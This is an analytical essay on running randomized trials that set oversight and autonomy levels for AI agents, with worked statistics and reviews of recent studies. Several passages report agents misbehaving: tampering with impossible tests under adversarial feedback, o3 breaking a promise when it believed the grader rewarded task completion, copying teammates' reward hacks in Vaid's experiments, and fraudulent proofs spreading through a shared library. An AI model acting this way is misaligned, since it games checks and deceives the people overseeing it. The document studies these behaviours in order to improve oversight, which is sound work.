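In ToolSandbox, a simulated phone, reviewing calls that build a timestamp from a date and time raised the benchmark's score by 6.9 points (95% interval 1.2 to 12.6). For the wider category of time and calculation tools, the gain was 1.8 points (−0.2 to 3.8). The contrast suggests that a company could concentrate its reviews on a few error-prone calls. However, the researchers examined 49 groups of calls and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Even if review made no difference anywhere, about two or three of the 49 intervals would exclude zero by chance. The timestamp result would not be statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of comparisons. Sawarni and colleagues treat such findings as candidates for separate trials.

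The third experiment randomized adversarial feedback instead of review. In ImpossibleBench, an agent attempts coding problems, some of which have tests that contradict each other. The rules forbid editing the tests but allow the agent to report the contradiction. After each of the first five failed attempts, the researchers randomly gave the agent either a neutral note or adversarial feedback that encouraged it to tamper with the tests. The adversarial feedback raised the rate of detected violations by 3.3 percentage points after the first failure and by 9.4 points after the fifth, when the agent had one attempt left.

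The evidence that agents become easier to corrupt as they run out of attempts is weak. If the two estimates are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference between them runs from about −1 to 13 points. The groups also differ, because an agent reaches a fifth failure only if it has not already solved the problem, reported the contradiction or broken the rules. In addition, later notes are randomized too, so many agents that receive a neutral note after the first failure get adversarial feedback later, whereas no more notes follow the one given after the fifth failure.

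The effect of adversarial feedback differed more clearly by progress. It raised violations by 5.7 points when at least 80% of the tests passed and by 0.3 points when fewer than half did. The same rough calculation gives an interval of about 1 to 9 points for the difference. This shows when the attack works best, but the experiment did not test whether a review at that point would stop it.

All three experiments used relatively small models, including GPT-5 nano from August 2025, on benchmarks that Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge stronger models may already have mastered. The reviewer was also an AI. It used high reasoning effort while the shop and phone agents used minimal or low effort, so some of the benefit may come from using more computation on a step. The reviewer could also replace an action with its own, whereas a human approver at level 2 mainly accepts or refuses it. And an AI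 reviewer doesn't get tired after fifty prompts, as Anthropic's paid testers may have.

### The case for replay

One objection is that software doesn't need a trial because it can be copied. A team could save everything just before an action, continue once with a review and once without, and compare the results. Doctors can't treat the same patient twice from the same starting point, so medicine relies on randomization.

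*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) is the strongest example of this approach. Its agents work in the simulated back office of an online retailer, where the same action in the same state always produces the same result. When an agent fails a task, another model analyzes the record and proposes one replacement action. The software restores the state before the original action by repeating the recorded actions and checking that every result matches exactly. The agent then continues five times from the replacement action and five times from the original.

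The control is a run that continues from the original action. When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at a random step without changing anything, the agent succeeded 27.7% of the time, so counting every success after a correction would exaggerate the correction's value. The best of 13 models still raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points over this control. We should not expect the same gain on ordinary tasks, because Canale and Soulis selected failures that agents made repeatedly.

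They also tested live supervision, in which a model sees each irreversible action before it takes effect and may replace one action per run, without knowing whether the run will fail. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45.2 points when it diagnosed failures afterwards, but by only 30.6 points when it supervised the same runs live. The other three models tested both ways showed no clear difference. Even so, a company choosing the automated check for level 3 should test it on live decisions, since a model that diagnoses past failures well may not supervise as well live.

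In an environment that can be reset, replay can be more precise than randomization. Suppose half of all tasks succeed 10% of the time without a review and 20% with one, while the other half succeed 80% and 90% of the time. For the same precision, comparing separate runs would take about twice as many runs as replaying pairs from the same saved state, because the difference between easy and hard tasks adds noise. Adjusting for predicted difficulty would remove some of that noise. Replay can also directly measure the effect of a review when no later reviews follow, without a structural nested mean model.

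The objection therefore holds for benchmarks, including the three that Sawarni and colleagues used. The customers in those benchmarks were simulated, and the researchers could have restarted the tasks from saved states. Randomized runs can still use fewer resources there when researchers have to answer many questions with one dataset, but they are not the only way to learn the causal effect.

### What replay cannot restore

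Even software can be harder to copy than it looks. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a benchmark whose tools sometimes fail at random. The restored copies had the same digital fingerprints as the saved states. Yet 9 of the 24 restored runs diverged from the original run when tools failed 5% of the time, and 20 diverged when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots left out the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. Saving that position removed every divergence.

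Comparing restored copies with each other would not have revealed the problem, because all the copies of a given state agreed. Pakhomov and Nijkamp therefore want researchers to measure and publish how often restored runs match the original. The final scores were the same in every case, though, and the test involved no AI model. It is unclear how much such errors would change an estimate of review's effect.

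Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, notes that AI models hosted by a provider can give different answers to the same input even at the setting meant to prevent this. Repeating each continuation and comparing averages mostly solves this problem. But Shah excludes real tools with side effects, and *Cost-Utility Alignment in LLM Agent Trajectories* (2026) lists hidden state, irreversible operations and changing external services as further obstacles. For example, a colleague may merge a conflicting change between a coding agent's original run and the replay, or a customer may already have acted on an incorrect email.

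Human reviewers are a more basic obstacle because they remember the commands they have already decided on, so the same person cannot judge a command afresh in a second run. Giving the second run to another reviewer mixes the effect of the review with differences between the two people, unless the team assigns reviewers at random. An AI stand-in could be reset, but it would have to reproduce human fatigue, learning and trust, which are among the things a trial of oversight needs to measure.

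A recent trial with students shows how randomization works when participants cannot be reset. In *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, Louie, Converse and colleagues (2026) had 25 psychotherapy students practise with simulated patients over five weeks. After each session, the software randomly chose one of four review activities, so the typical student was randomized seven times. Students gave the highest ratings to an activity that combined AI feedback with reflection on particular responses, but those who had just done it asked fewer strong questions in their next session. The ratings covered only 91 of 171 sessions, so the preference is uncertain.

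The main reason for the example trial is that effects carry over from one period to the next. A company can restore its code to week 4, but that doesn't undo what the team has since learned, how its trust in the agent has changed or what customers have experienced. A randomized trial doesn't need to undo these changes, but it needs many deployments and shows only average effects.

### What to settle before a twelve-week trial

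Short experiments can help define the oversight levels. Level 2 requires approval for "consequential" actions, a term that teams could interpret differently. A company could run its agent on past tasks in a copy of its codebase, replay or randomize reviews of each type of command, and see which reviews prevent failures. It should still require approval for commands that could do severe damage, even if the experiment finds no benefit from reviewing them, because a few thousand runs may not include a severe accident.

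For level 3, the company could compare an automated check that only blocks actions with one that also proposes alternatives, and settle on the better version before the trial starts. If neither version improved on letting the agent act alone, there would be little point in enrolling hundreds of deployments to find out when agents should move up to level 3.

None of this would show whether four good weeks justify a promotion. Qian and colleagues describe a similar split in BariFit, a programme for people who have had weight-loss surgery. Every morning, the researchers randomized whether each person got a reminder to record food, to learn what a single reminder does. But they assigned each person's method for setting step goals only once, for all 120 days, because they wanted to know which complete method works better. Staged autonomy rules, like the methods for setting step goals, are complete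 methods.

The two kinds of experiment can also run together. At level 3, humans already audit a sample of the agent's actions. If the team draws that sample at random and records each action's chance of being audited, every level-3 deployment contains a micro-randomized trial with no extra reviews. The team could then compare how often people later revert the agent's work after audited and unaudited actions. This comparison would probably understate the value of auditing, because people also use what they learn from one audit to handle actions that nobody audits.

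## Which signals should widen or narrow autonomy

In the example trial, one preset check at week 4 decides whether a deployment moves down or becomes eligible to move up. The team is choosing an oversight level, so it needs a check that predicts how much a different level would change the result. The agent's error rate is a natural choice because it predicts failure, but it may not show whether more oversight would help, since an agent can be very likely to fail in ways that no reviewer would notice.

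### Equal risk, different benefit

Suppose two agents at level 3 each have a 30% chance of causing a serious defect in the next eight weeks. Agent A sometimes runs the right command on the wrong server, which a person reading the command would usually notice. Agent B misunderstands the tax rules and writes clean code that calculates the wrong amount, and its reviewers don't know the rules either. Moving both agents down to level 2 would cut A's risk to 10% but leave B's at 30%.

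Both agents have the same risk, so a rule that uses only risk must treat them alike. Suppose a company has 100 agents of each type, and eight weeks of approvals for one agent harm a team as much as 0.12 of a serious defect. Moving all 200 agents down prevents 20 defects, but the approvals do as much harm as 24. Leaving them all at level 3 gains nothing. Moving down only the type-A agents prevents the same 20 defects, and the approvals do as much harm as 12, for a net gain of 8. No rule based on risk alone can match this, even if every risk estimate is correct.

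In depression research, *Individual Prediction of Optimal Treatment Allocation Between Electroconvulsive Therapy or Ketamine* calls a variable prognostic if it predicts how a patient will do, and prescriptive if it predicts which treatment will work better. For a signal X in the agent trial, the prognostic quantity is E[Y(stay) | X], the expected outcome at the present level. The prescriptive quantity is E[Y(up) − Y(stay) | X], the expected effect of moving up. X is a good tailoring variable if this effect is positive at some values of X and negative at others.

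### Measuring the value of an intervention by replay

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, measured how much the distinction matters within a single task. They used ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does chores through text commands. They replayed each task to a chosen point, then recorded the results of letting the agent continue, handing over to an expert planner, and stopping the task. A success earned 1 point and a failure lost 1, with small deductions for a handoff and for each step. Stopping earned 0.

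A controller's regret is the points it loses by not choosing the best option. If the expert would have earned 0.85 and the controller quits, the regret is 0.85. Zhang and colleagues trained several versions of the same type of predictor on the same 26 features of the agent's record, changing only what each version learned to predict. For the first five versions, the controller chose among the options by applying two cut-offs to the prediction. The last version predicted two quantities, so it needed a different decision step.

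| What the predictor learned | Average regret |
|---|---|
| Whether continuing would fail | 0.513 |
| Points from continuing | 0.451 |
| Whether the expert would succeed | 0.124 |
| Points from the expert minus points from continuing | 0.152 |
| Points from the expert | 0.094 |
| Points from the expert and from continuing, separately | 0.069 |

Learning the points from the expert instead of the risk of failure removed more than four-fifths of the regret (95% interval for the reduction: 0.340 to 0.501). Regret also fell, from 0.295 to 0.098, in a second set of tasks where most of the branching points were midway through.

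High-risk states explain the difference. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 0.7, handing over to the expert was best in 46% of states and quitting was best in 48%. A high failure score therefore correctly indicated that the agent should not continue, but it did not show whether the expert could still rescue the task.

Better calibration does not solve this problem. A score is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the cases it rates as 80% likely to fail do fail. Zhang and colleagues recalibrated the agent's own confidence score and cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006, but regret stayed at 0.318. Recalibration changed the scores but kept the states in the same order, so a cut-off could not select any new group of states.

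They then tested fixed controllers on 300 unseen tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over instead of the expert planner. The controller trained on the results of each option handed off 35% of tasks and had an overall success rate of 45%. A controller triggered by failure risk handed off 48% and had an overall success rate of 37%. Handing off every task gave a 40% success rate.

The practical gain is smaller than it looks from these percentages. Under the study's scoring, the better controller averaged 0.020 points per task and the failure-triggered one averaged −0.146, but quitting every task at the first decision would have averaged −0.010. The agents were also small models that succeeded alone in only 24% of tasks. On two sets of reasoning questions, where the intervention was to have the same model check its answer, regret fell by 0.029 and 0.019, and the interval for the second reduction included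 zero. The result seems most relevant to oversight that can rescue a large share of failures. A company would have to establish whether its own reviewers can do that.

### Interventions that do harm

Closer oversight can also spoil work that would have succeeded. In *The Intervention Paradox*, Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict failure and let it interrupt agents by undoing the last action or adding a warning. The predictor had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning it rated a failing case as more likely to fail than a successful one 94% of the time. But its interruptions cut one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points on a set of research questions, while barely affecting another's.

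Three quantities account for the net effect. Let p be the share of tasks that fail without intervention, r the share of those failures that intervention rescues, and d the share of successes that it disrupts. Then

change in success rate = p × r − (1 − p) × d,

which is positive only if p > d / (r + d). In a pilot with 50 ALFWorld tasks, Vasudev and colleagues estimated r at 12% and d at 56%, so intervention would help only if at least 82% of tasks failed without it. About 89% did, and intervention raised success by 2.8 points in the larger test that followed. The pilot predicted the right direction, but only about five of its 50 tasks would have succeeded in any one run, so the disruption rate was a rough estimate.

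A human reviewer at level 2 can disrupt work by refusing a correct action or delaying an urgent fix. A company that moves every risky agent down therefore needs to estimate both disruption (d) and rescue (r). When an agent usually succeeds, its reviewers have many more chances to disrupt its work than to rescue it.

The main argument for using risk anyway is that effects are much harder to estimate. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compared the two approaches using five randomized trials, including trials of job training, smaller school classes and acupuncture. Choosing people by their expected benefit worked substantially better than choosing them by risk when the benefit could be estimated accurately. But the researchers achieved that accuracy by giving the model partial access to the outcomes in advance. Most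 of the trials did not contain enough information to predict who would benefit.

The potential gain can still be large. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reports that in one trial, intensive blood pressure treatment reduced cardiovascular risk by 9.36 percentage points among people with a predicted benefit and by 1.65 points among those with high blood pressure. A company without trial data has little choice but to start with risk. It can then use the trial to test whether another signal would be a better basis for choosing.

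### Candidate signals

The audited error rate is the share of a random sample of actions that an independent auditor judges wrong. It measures risk fairly directly, but it does not show whether a reviewer could have caught the errors. Suppose agents A and B each make four errors in 50 actions, and three of A's errors are visible in the approval request but none of B's are. Their error rates are the same, but closer review would presumably help A more. The auditor could therefore also record whether someone who saw only the approval request should have noticed each error.

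For a promotion from level 2 to level 3, a team could estimate the effect even more closely by running level 3's automated check silently during the first four weeks, logging what it would have blocked while people continue to make the decisions. After the promotion, the team would lose protection against the kinds of errors that people stopped but the check would have allowed. If there are no such errors, the approvals may be adding little, either because the agent is good or because nobody is reading the requests.

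Severity should be assessed separately, because an average can hide a near miss that would have deleted a customer database. Hsu and colleagues set minimum safety requirements, and an agent that fails one cannot receive their certification, however good its average performance. A staged rule could similarly block promotion after any near miss above a set severity. However, the severity of one event is a poor measure of how often it will recur, and near misses are recorded only if somebody stops or notices them.

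Counts of blocked actions and reviewer corrections are easy to collect because the software already logs them. But both depend on the system or person doing the blocking or correcting, as well as on the agent. Auto mode's block count, for instance, can rise because the classifier lacks context, and a low correction rate may mean that the reviewer approves everything.

Task type is known before the agent starts work, so the oversight level cannot change it if the team fixes the assignments in advance. There is also some direct evidence that task type matters, since Sawarni and colleagues found that the effect of review differs between types of tool call.

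Task difficulty can, however, distort every other signal. In *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, Shi and Assunção (2026) studied seven models attempting the same 500 software problems. Predictors based on the agent's work in progress reached an AUROC of about 0.62, while a score based only on how many other models had failed the problem reached 0.92. Once the researchers accounted for problem difficulty and model identity, the work in progress added no measurable predictive value.

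The same problem could affect the week-4 check. Suppose an agent makes errors in 5% of easy tasks and 25% of hard ones. A team that gives it 10% hard tasks will see a 7% error rate, while a team that gives it 50% hard tasks will see 15%. With a 10% limit, the same agent passes in one team and fails in the other. The check could compare each agent's error rate with the rate expected for its mix of tasks. But if review helps most on hard tasks, the team should also use task difficulty to set the level of autonomy.

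Shi and Assunção note that different causes of failure call for different responses. A hard problem may need a person, a weak model may need replacing, and a run that failed by chance may only need another attempt. In repeated runs of two older models, differences between problems accounted for 53% of the variation in results, and chance variation between runs accounted for 42%. A team that tightens oversight after every failure will therefore often be reacting to the problem or to chance.

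| Signal | Main weakness | How to make it more useful for setting the level |
|---|---|---|
| Audited error rate | Mixes errors that review could and could not catch | Record which errors the approval request would reveal |
| Severity of near misses | Few events, and only those somebody noticed | Use a fixed limit instead of an average |
| Blocked actions | Includes mistaken blocks | Audit a sample of blocked and allowed actions |
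| Reviewer corrections | Fall when reviewers stop paying attention | Combine with planted errors |
| Task type | Teams may choose easy work to pass | Fix the tasks or categories in advance |

### Misclassification near the threshold

Even a good signal gives unreliable decisions when the check uses few actions. Suppose agents with an error rate above 5% should fail. Auditors examine 50 actions from each deployment, and three or more errors count as a fail. With 500 actions, the equivalent limit would be 26 or more. If errors occur independently, the binomial distribution gives the chance of failing:

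| True error rate | Fails with 50 audited actions | Fails with 500 audited actions |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8% | Under 1% |
| 4% | 32% | 11% |
| 6% | 58% | 80% |
| 10% | 89% | Over 99% |

A check of 50 actions wrongly fails nearly a third of agents with a 4% error rate and wrongly passes 42% of those with a 6% error rate. It is much more accurate for agents whose error rates are far from the limit. Errors within one task tend to occur together, so 50 real actions usually provide less information than this calculation assumes.

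These mistakes do not invalidate the trial, because the average outcome under a rule, such as failing an agent after three errors in 50 actions, includes every agent that the rule misclassifies. The mistakes may also do little harm. If 5% is the error rate at which changing the level goes from helpful to harmful, the choice of level hardly matters for agents with error rates near 5%. But a company usually picks such a limit by judgment, and the true turning point could be 1% or 12%.

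Repeating the check makes wrongful demotion more likely. An agent with a constant 4% error rate has a 69% chance of failing at least one of three checks. Separate limits for promotion and demotion would make its level more stable. If demotion required at least five errors, this agent's chance of demotion at each check would fall from 32% to 5%. But an agent with a 10% error rate would then avoid demotion 43% of the time.

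### Interaction terms and Q-learning

Once the trial is over, its random assignments can reveal whether a signal is worth using. Take the deployments that started at level 2 and passed with zero, one or two errors. Let X be the number of errors, let U be 1 for deployments that moved up and 0 for those that stayed, and let Y be a score out of 100 at week 12. The analyst fits

Y = β₀ + β₁X + β₂U + β₃UX.

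The coefficient β₁ measures how well errors predict the outcome of deployments that stay. The effect of moving up is β₂ + β₃X, so the interaction coefficient β₃ measures how this effect changes with the number of errors. Suppose the estimates are β₀ = 74, β₁ = −4, β₂ = 9 and β₃ = −6:

| Errors in 50 audited actions | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score if the deployment stays | 74 | 70 | 66 |
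| Expected score if it moves up | 83 | 73 | 63 |
| Effect of moving up | +9 | +3 | −3 |

Promotion helps deployments with zero or one error and hurts those with two. *Missing data in microrandomized trials* describes such changes of direction, called crossover interactions, as typical of plausible tailoring variables. If β₃ were zero, errors would still predict lower scores, but promotion would add 9 points to every deployment's score, so the error count would not help decide which to promote.

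The trial can therefore support a stricter limit for promotion but not a looser one. No deployment with three errors moves up, so any estimate for those deployments would depend on assuming that the straight line continues. A company that suspects its check is too strict would have to randomize some deployments that narrowly failed, if it could do so safely. The analyst should also record the number of errors, not only whether the deployment passed. As *A simulation study on estimating biomarker–treatment interaction effects in randomized trials* notes, dividing a measurement into categories makes a real interaction harder to detect.

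Q-learning applies the same analysis to both decisions, working backwards:

1. For each starting level, fit a regression like the one above to the deployments that passed.
2. Give each passing deployment the expected score under its better option: 83, 73 or 66 in the table. Deployments that failed keep their observed scores.
3. Compare the averages of these new scores between the two starting levels, and choose the higher one.

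Suppose 100 deployments started at level 2, with 20 at each of the three error counts and 40 that failed and averaged 50. With tailoring, the average across all 100 is 64.4. Promoting every deployment that passed would give 63.8, so tailoring adds only 0.6 points.

*A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (Wang and Tom, 2026) works through a simulated example with 500 people and two treatment decisions. The estimated effect of the second treatment is 479.88 − 1.54L₂, where L₂ is a measurement taken just before that treatment, so the rule is to treat anyone whose L₂ is below about 312. Wang and Tom warn that Q-learning can find the wrong rule if either regression has the wrong form. The risk is particularly high at the first decision, because choosing the better option at the second makes the relationship that the first regression has to fit curved. The agent trial avoids this problem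 if step 3 compares only two averages, but not if the starting level also depends on something like the team's years of experience.

The two steps need separate regressions. *Adaptive Antiretroviral Therapy Adherence Interventions for Youth Living With HIV* explains that a single regression containing both decisions can be biased even in a randomized trial. For example, good project tests and close review might both help a deployment pass. Among deployments that passed, those that started with looser review would then tend to have better tests, so a comparison of looser and closer review would partly reflect the difference in tests. The HIV trial's plan also treats its search for tailoring variables as exploratory, because the researchers did not choose the sample size for that search.

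The search can produce rules that look effective only because of noise. Suppose promotion has no effect on any deployment's score, and scores have a standard deviation of 20. An analyst divides the passing deployments by project type, with 15 promoted and 15 unpromoted in each group, and picks whichever option did better for each type. On average, this rule will appear to beat promoting every passing deployment by about 3 points. In the table above, the real advantage of tailoring over promoting every passing deployment is 1 point.

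The number of possible interactions grows quickly. In a trial on student drinking with 591 participants, *Modified interactive Q-learning for attenuating the impact of model misspecification* includes race, gender, a parent's drinking problem and several measures of drinking habits and expectations, each with its own interaction. To limit overfitting, *Optimal individualized decision rules from a multi-arm trial* uses penalized regression, which can shrink weak interactions or drop them. A company should still name two or three candidate signals before the trial.

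### When the oversight level changes the signal

Closer review can make an agent look worse by finding more of its errors. Suppose two identical agents each make 20 errors in four weeks, one at level 2 and one at level 3. If attentive reviewers at level 2 find 70% of the errors and the checks at level 3 find 30%, the records show 14 errors for the first agent and 6 for the second. With a limit of 10 recorded errors, the first agent moves down and the second becomes eligible to move up.

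The bias could also run the other way. If reviewers caught 13.6% of errors and the automated check caught 89%, as Anthropic's paid testers and classifier did, the level-2 record would contain about 3 errors and the level-3 record about 18. The two detection rates could differ much less for ordinary coding errors.

In the invented figures used earlier, 60% of deployments passed at level 2 and 80% at level 3. A difference in detection alone could produce that gap. The trial would still compare the four rules fairly as written, because each rule includes the check. But a company with more attentive reviewers would pass different agents under the same written rule, and might get different results from promoting them.

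Unequal detection is a bigger problem when it affects the week-12 outcome. Deployments under 3-up can spend the last eight weeks at level 4, where people rely largely on the agent's own reports. If the researchers counted only the defects that each team recorded, 3-up could appear safest because its teams missed more of them.

### Agents and teams that aim for the check

A measure can also lose its value because the agent adapts to it. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do what they believe a grader rewards when this conflicts with what their developers want. A grader here is any process that scores a model's behaviour, including a monitor during normal use.

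Researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a training run that did not include safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents. The first copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The second copy's documents reversed the two preferences. Each model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, although breaking the promise would let it finish a coding task.

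| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded task completion | Broke the promise if it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version kept its promise reliably only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A good score on an honesty check would therefore be weak evidence of how it behaves when it believes nobody is grading for honesty. The gap between the two beliefs was also much larger for the late version in a second test, on falsifying reports.

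This evidence is limited for current products because the models were intermediate versions of an older system, and training them on invented documents may have had side effects. Højmark and colleagues also cite more recent evidence from Anthropic. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model did not write about it. A model that is aware of a grader will not necessarily cheat, but its awareness makes a visible four-week check a weaker basis for granting eight weeks of greater freedom.

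An agent could defeat the check without wanting autonomy. If the check counts reverted changes, an agent that tries to score well could make many tiny, safe changes and leave the difficult work unfinished. Teams have a more obvious motive, which is to reduce approval requests. A manager could save the hard tasks for week 5 or quietly fix the agent's errors before an auditor sees them.

The SMART would detect some of this gaming, because promoted deployments would do worse in weeks 5 to 12 than their early records suggested. It would miss gaming that continues until the end of the trial if the final outcome uses the same visible measure. Gaming could also increase after the trial, once teams know the rule and later models have learned about it from published documents.

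### Equal audits, hidden samples and later outcomes

The simplest way to make records comparable is to audit the same number of randomly chosen actions at every level. Auditors should follow the same instructions for every action and not know its level. They should sample from all the actions that agents propose, including those that a person or program later stopped. If they sampled only completed actions, the agent would seem more reliable at level 2 because reviewers had blocked its mistakes.

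These audits must not turn into extra oversight. If teams received the findings every day, every level would include close feedback from an outside expert. The auditors can hold routine findings until week 4 and report only immediate dangers before then. For 400 deployments with 50 actions each, the trial would need 20,000 audits, or about 1,700 hours at five minutes per action. An AI model could do the first review, provided that the same model reviewed the actions from every level and people checked a sample of its judgments.

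The sample of actions to be audited should stay hidden from agents and teams. Choosing ordinary actions after they happen is safer than relying only on special tests, because the agent has no sign that an action will be audited when it takes it. The audits should continue at the same rate after week 4. Otherwise, an agent or a manager could learn that careful work matters only for the first month.

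The researchers could use later outcomes to test the check itself. They could follow the code written in weeks 1 to 4 until week 12 or beyond, and count reverted changes, security fixes, customer complaints and outages. If code from deployments that passed the check caused as many problems as similar code from those that failed, the check probably measured something other than quality. Customer complaints and outages are especially useful because they depend less on how closely the team was watching. These later outcomes come too late to decide a promotion at week 4, but the researchers can use them to choose the early signal that decides promotions in the next version of the rule.

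## What to randomize when agents share models, staff and information

The example trial randomizes each deployment separately and treats each result as independent evidence. That is reasonable if the deployments are unrelated, but most would run the same few models, and many would share reviewers, code libraries and stored notes. The researchers therefore have to decide whether to randomize deployments, smaller units such as tasks, or larger units such as organizations.

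### Six possible units

| Unit | What a random draw can test | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Whether reviewing one step improves the task | Later steps depend on earlier ones |
| Task | Which level suits one piece of work | People choose which tasks to submit and learn from one to the next |
| User | How one person works at a given level | Colleagues share code and advice |
| Team | Whether a staged rule works for a group and its agents | Teams may share reviewers and software |
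| Organization | Whether a company-wide rule works | Few organizations will enrol |
| Model version | Whether a rule works better with one version than another | Only a handful of versions exist |

Testing a staged rule requires a unit that lasts long enough to build a record and then work at the new level. This excludes actions and most tasks, although small units like these are plentiful. Sawarni and colleagues, who randomized single tool calls, could collect thousands of draws from a few hundred tasks. In the example trial, a deployment is effectively a team if each team runs one agent. If a team runs four, the researchers must choose whether to randomize the agents separately or move all four together.

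### Thousands of runs of one model

More runs make an estimate more precise only for the models that produced them. Suppose the effect of promotion varies between models with a standard deviation of τ. If researchers test M models in N runs altogether, the standard error for the average effect across models is roughly

√(τ²/M + v/N),

where v/N is the ordinary sampling variance. Let τ be 8 percentage points, and let 10,000 runs give a sampling error of 1 point. If all the runs use one model, the standard error is 8.1 points, and a million more runs could not bring it below 8. Ten models with 1,000 runs each would bring it down to 2.7. Even that assumes the ten are a fair sample of the models people care about, which ten releases from one company are not.

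Models can differ greatly in how readily they copy a teammate's cheating, which Vaid (2026) tested in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. One accepted cheat in the team's record raised the cheating rate by 52 percentage points for OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, 77 for gpt-4.1 and 41 for gpt-5.6-terra. Claude Opus 5.5 did not cheat in any of the 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Its true rate in this setting could still be as high as about 4%, and the result is little evidence about other Claude models. Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. Of the 20,111 agents in Vaid's experiments, 16,129 ran gpt-5.6-luna, so most of the detailed findings concern that model.

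Runs of one model may not be independent either. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) includes an exploratory study in which groups of 18 or 72 copies of GPT-6 Sol made choices that were supposed to be random. Reasoning made the groups' combined choices worse when every copy read the same context note, but this effect disappeared when each copy also had a private identifier. Copies that reason from identical text may tend to reach the same answer. If 50 deployments fail after loading the same faulty instruction file, their failures are closer to one piece of evidence than to 50.

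### How one deployment's level affects another

Interference occurs when one unit's assignment changes another unit's outcome. The potential outcomes used so far, such as Y(3, up), depend only on a deployment's own assignments. With interference, a deployment's outcome depends on every deployment's assignments. With 400 deployments and two possible starting levels, each deployment has 2⁴⁰⁰ potential outcomes before later assignments are counted. A company choosing one starting level for all its agents wants to compare the average outcome if every deployment starts at level 3 with the average if every deployment starts at level 2. A trial that mixes the levels within the company may estimate a different quantity.

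Shared reviewers show how much the two can differ. Suppose one reviewer supervises four agents and can read 120 requests a week carefully, catching 70% of the errors in them. The reviewer skims any further requests and catches 10% of the errors in those. An agent at level 2 sends 50 requests a week. An agent at level 3 sends 10 actions a week for audit, and the automated check and the audits together catch 60% of its errors.

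| The reviewer's four agents | Requests per week | Errors caught at level 2 | Errors caught at level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at level 2 | 200 | 46% | – |
| Two at each level | 120 | 70% | 60% |
| All at level 3 | 40 | – | 60% |

A trial that put two agents at each level would find that level 2 catches 10 points more errors than level 3, but only because the agents at level 3 free the reviewer's time for the others. If the company then moved every agent to level 2, it would lose that extra reviewer time and catch 14 points fewer errors than at level 3.

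Agents can also affect each other through shared code and memory. If an agent at level 4 merges a faulty function, an agent at level 2 may build on it, and the resulting defect counts against level 2. The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a group of agents writing mathematical proofs. One agent found that it could redefine the symbols in a theorem so that an unproven conjecture became trivially true. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents looking for good techniques found the fraudulent ones. The group soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems.

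People carry information between deployments too. A developer whose agent works at level 3 might write a useful test and pass it to a colleague whose agent works at level 2, which would make the levels look more alike.

### Vaid's experiments on copied cheating

Vaid studied imitation directly in 17 preregistered experiments. The agents worked on problems from ImpossibleBench in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit particular tests and told agents to report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

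gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of past submissions, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions explaining that the system accepted code that passed the visible tests. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. A seemingly neutral description of how approval works can therefore change behaviour, so a trial should use the same wording at every autonomy level unless the wording is part of the level itself.

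Once live teammates had filled the record, 94% of the agents that saw an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This comparison alone does not show that agents copied the cheats, because teammates worked on the same problem and some problems may lead to more cheating than others. The experiments with planted records are stronger evidence because Vaid chose what each agent saw. In those experiments, gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate rose from 44% with no accepted cheat in the record to 96% with one and 100% with three.

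Rejecting the cheat reduced copying but did not stop it. When the record also showed that auditors had later overturned the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record also cheated. The rejected code may have shown them a method that worked. In the example trial, a reviewer at level 2 could therefore block a bad action and still leave an example for other agents to copy.

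Vaid studied spread on a larger scale in 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code that its six neighbors had submitted in the previous round, but not whether that code had been accepted or rejected. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted honest agents submitted correct code. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. In the networks as a whole, the cheating rate was 44% among agents that had a cheating neighbor and 2% among those that had none.

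Agents acquired cheating neighbors as the experiment went on, so the 44% and 2% don't come from two randomized groups. No agent cheated on a second problem, which accounted for a third of the observations. If the two percentages pool both problems, part of the gap is due to which problem the agents worked on rather than to their neighbors. Still, the rise in cheating over successive rounds and the experiments with planted records are strong evidence that much of the cheating spread by copying.

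Warnings slowed the spread. When the planted honest agents posted that the test was faulty, 12% of agents were cheating after three rounds, compared with 30% without the warnings. Each group had 764 live agents, but they came from only four networks of 191, and Vaid varied the warnings by network. Timing mattered in small teams, where, after a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents copied an unlabeled cheat and 82% copied one that the system had already accepted.

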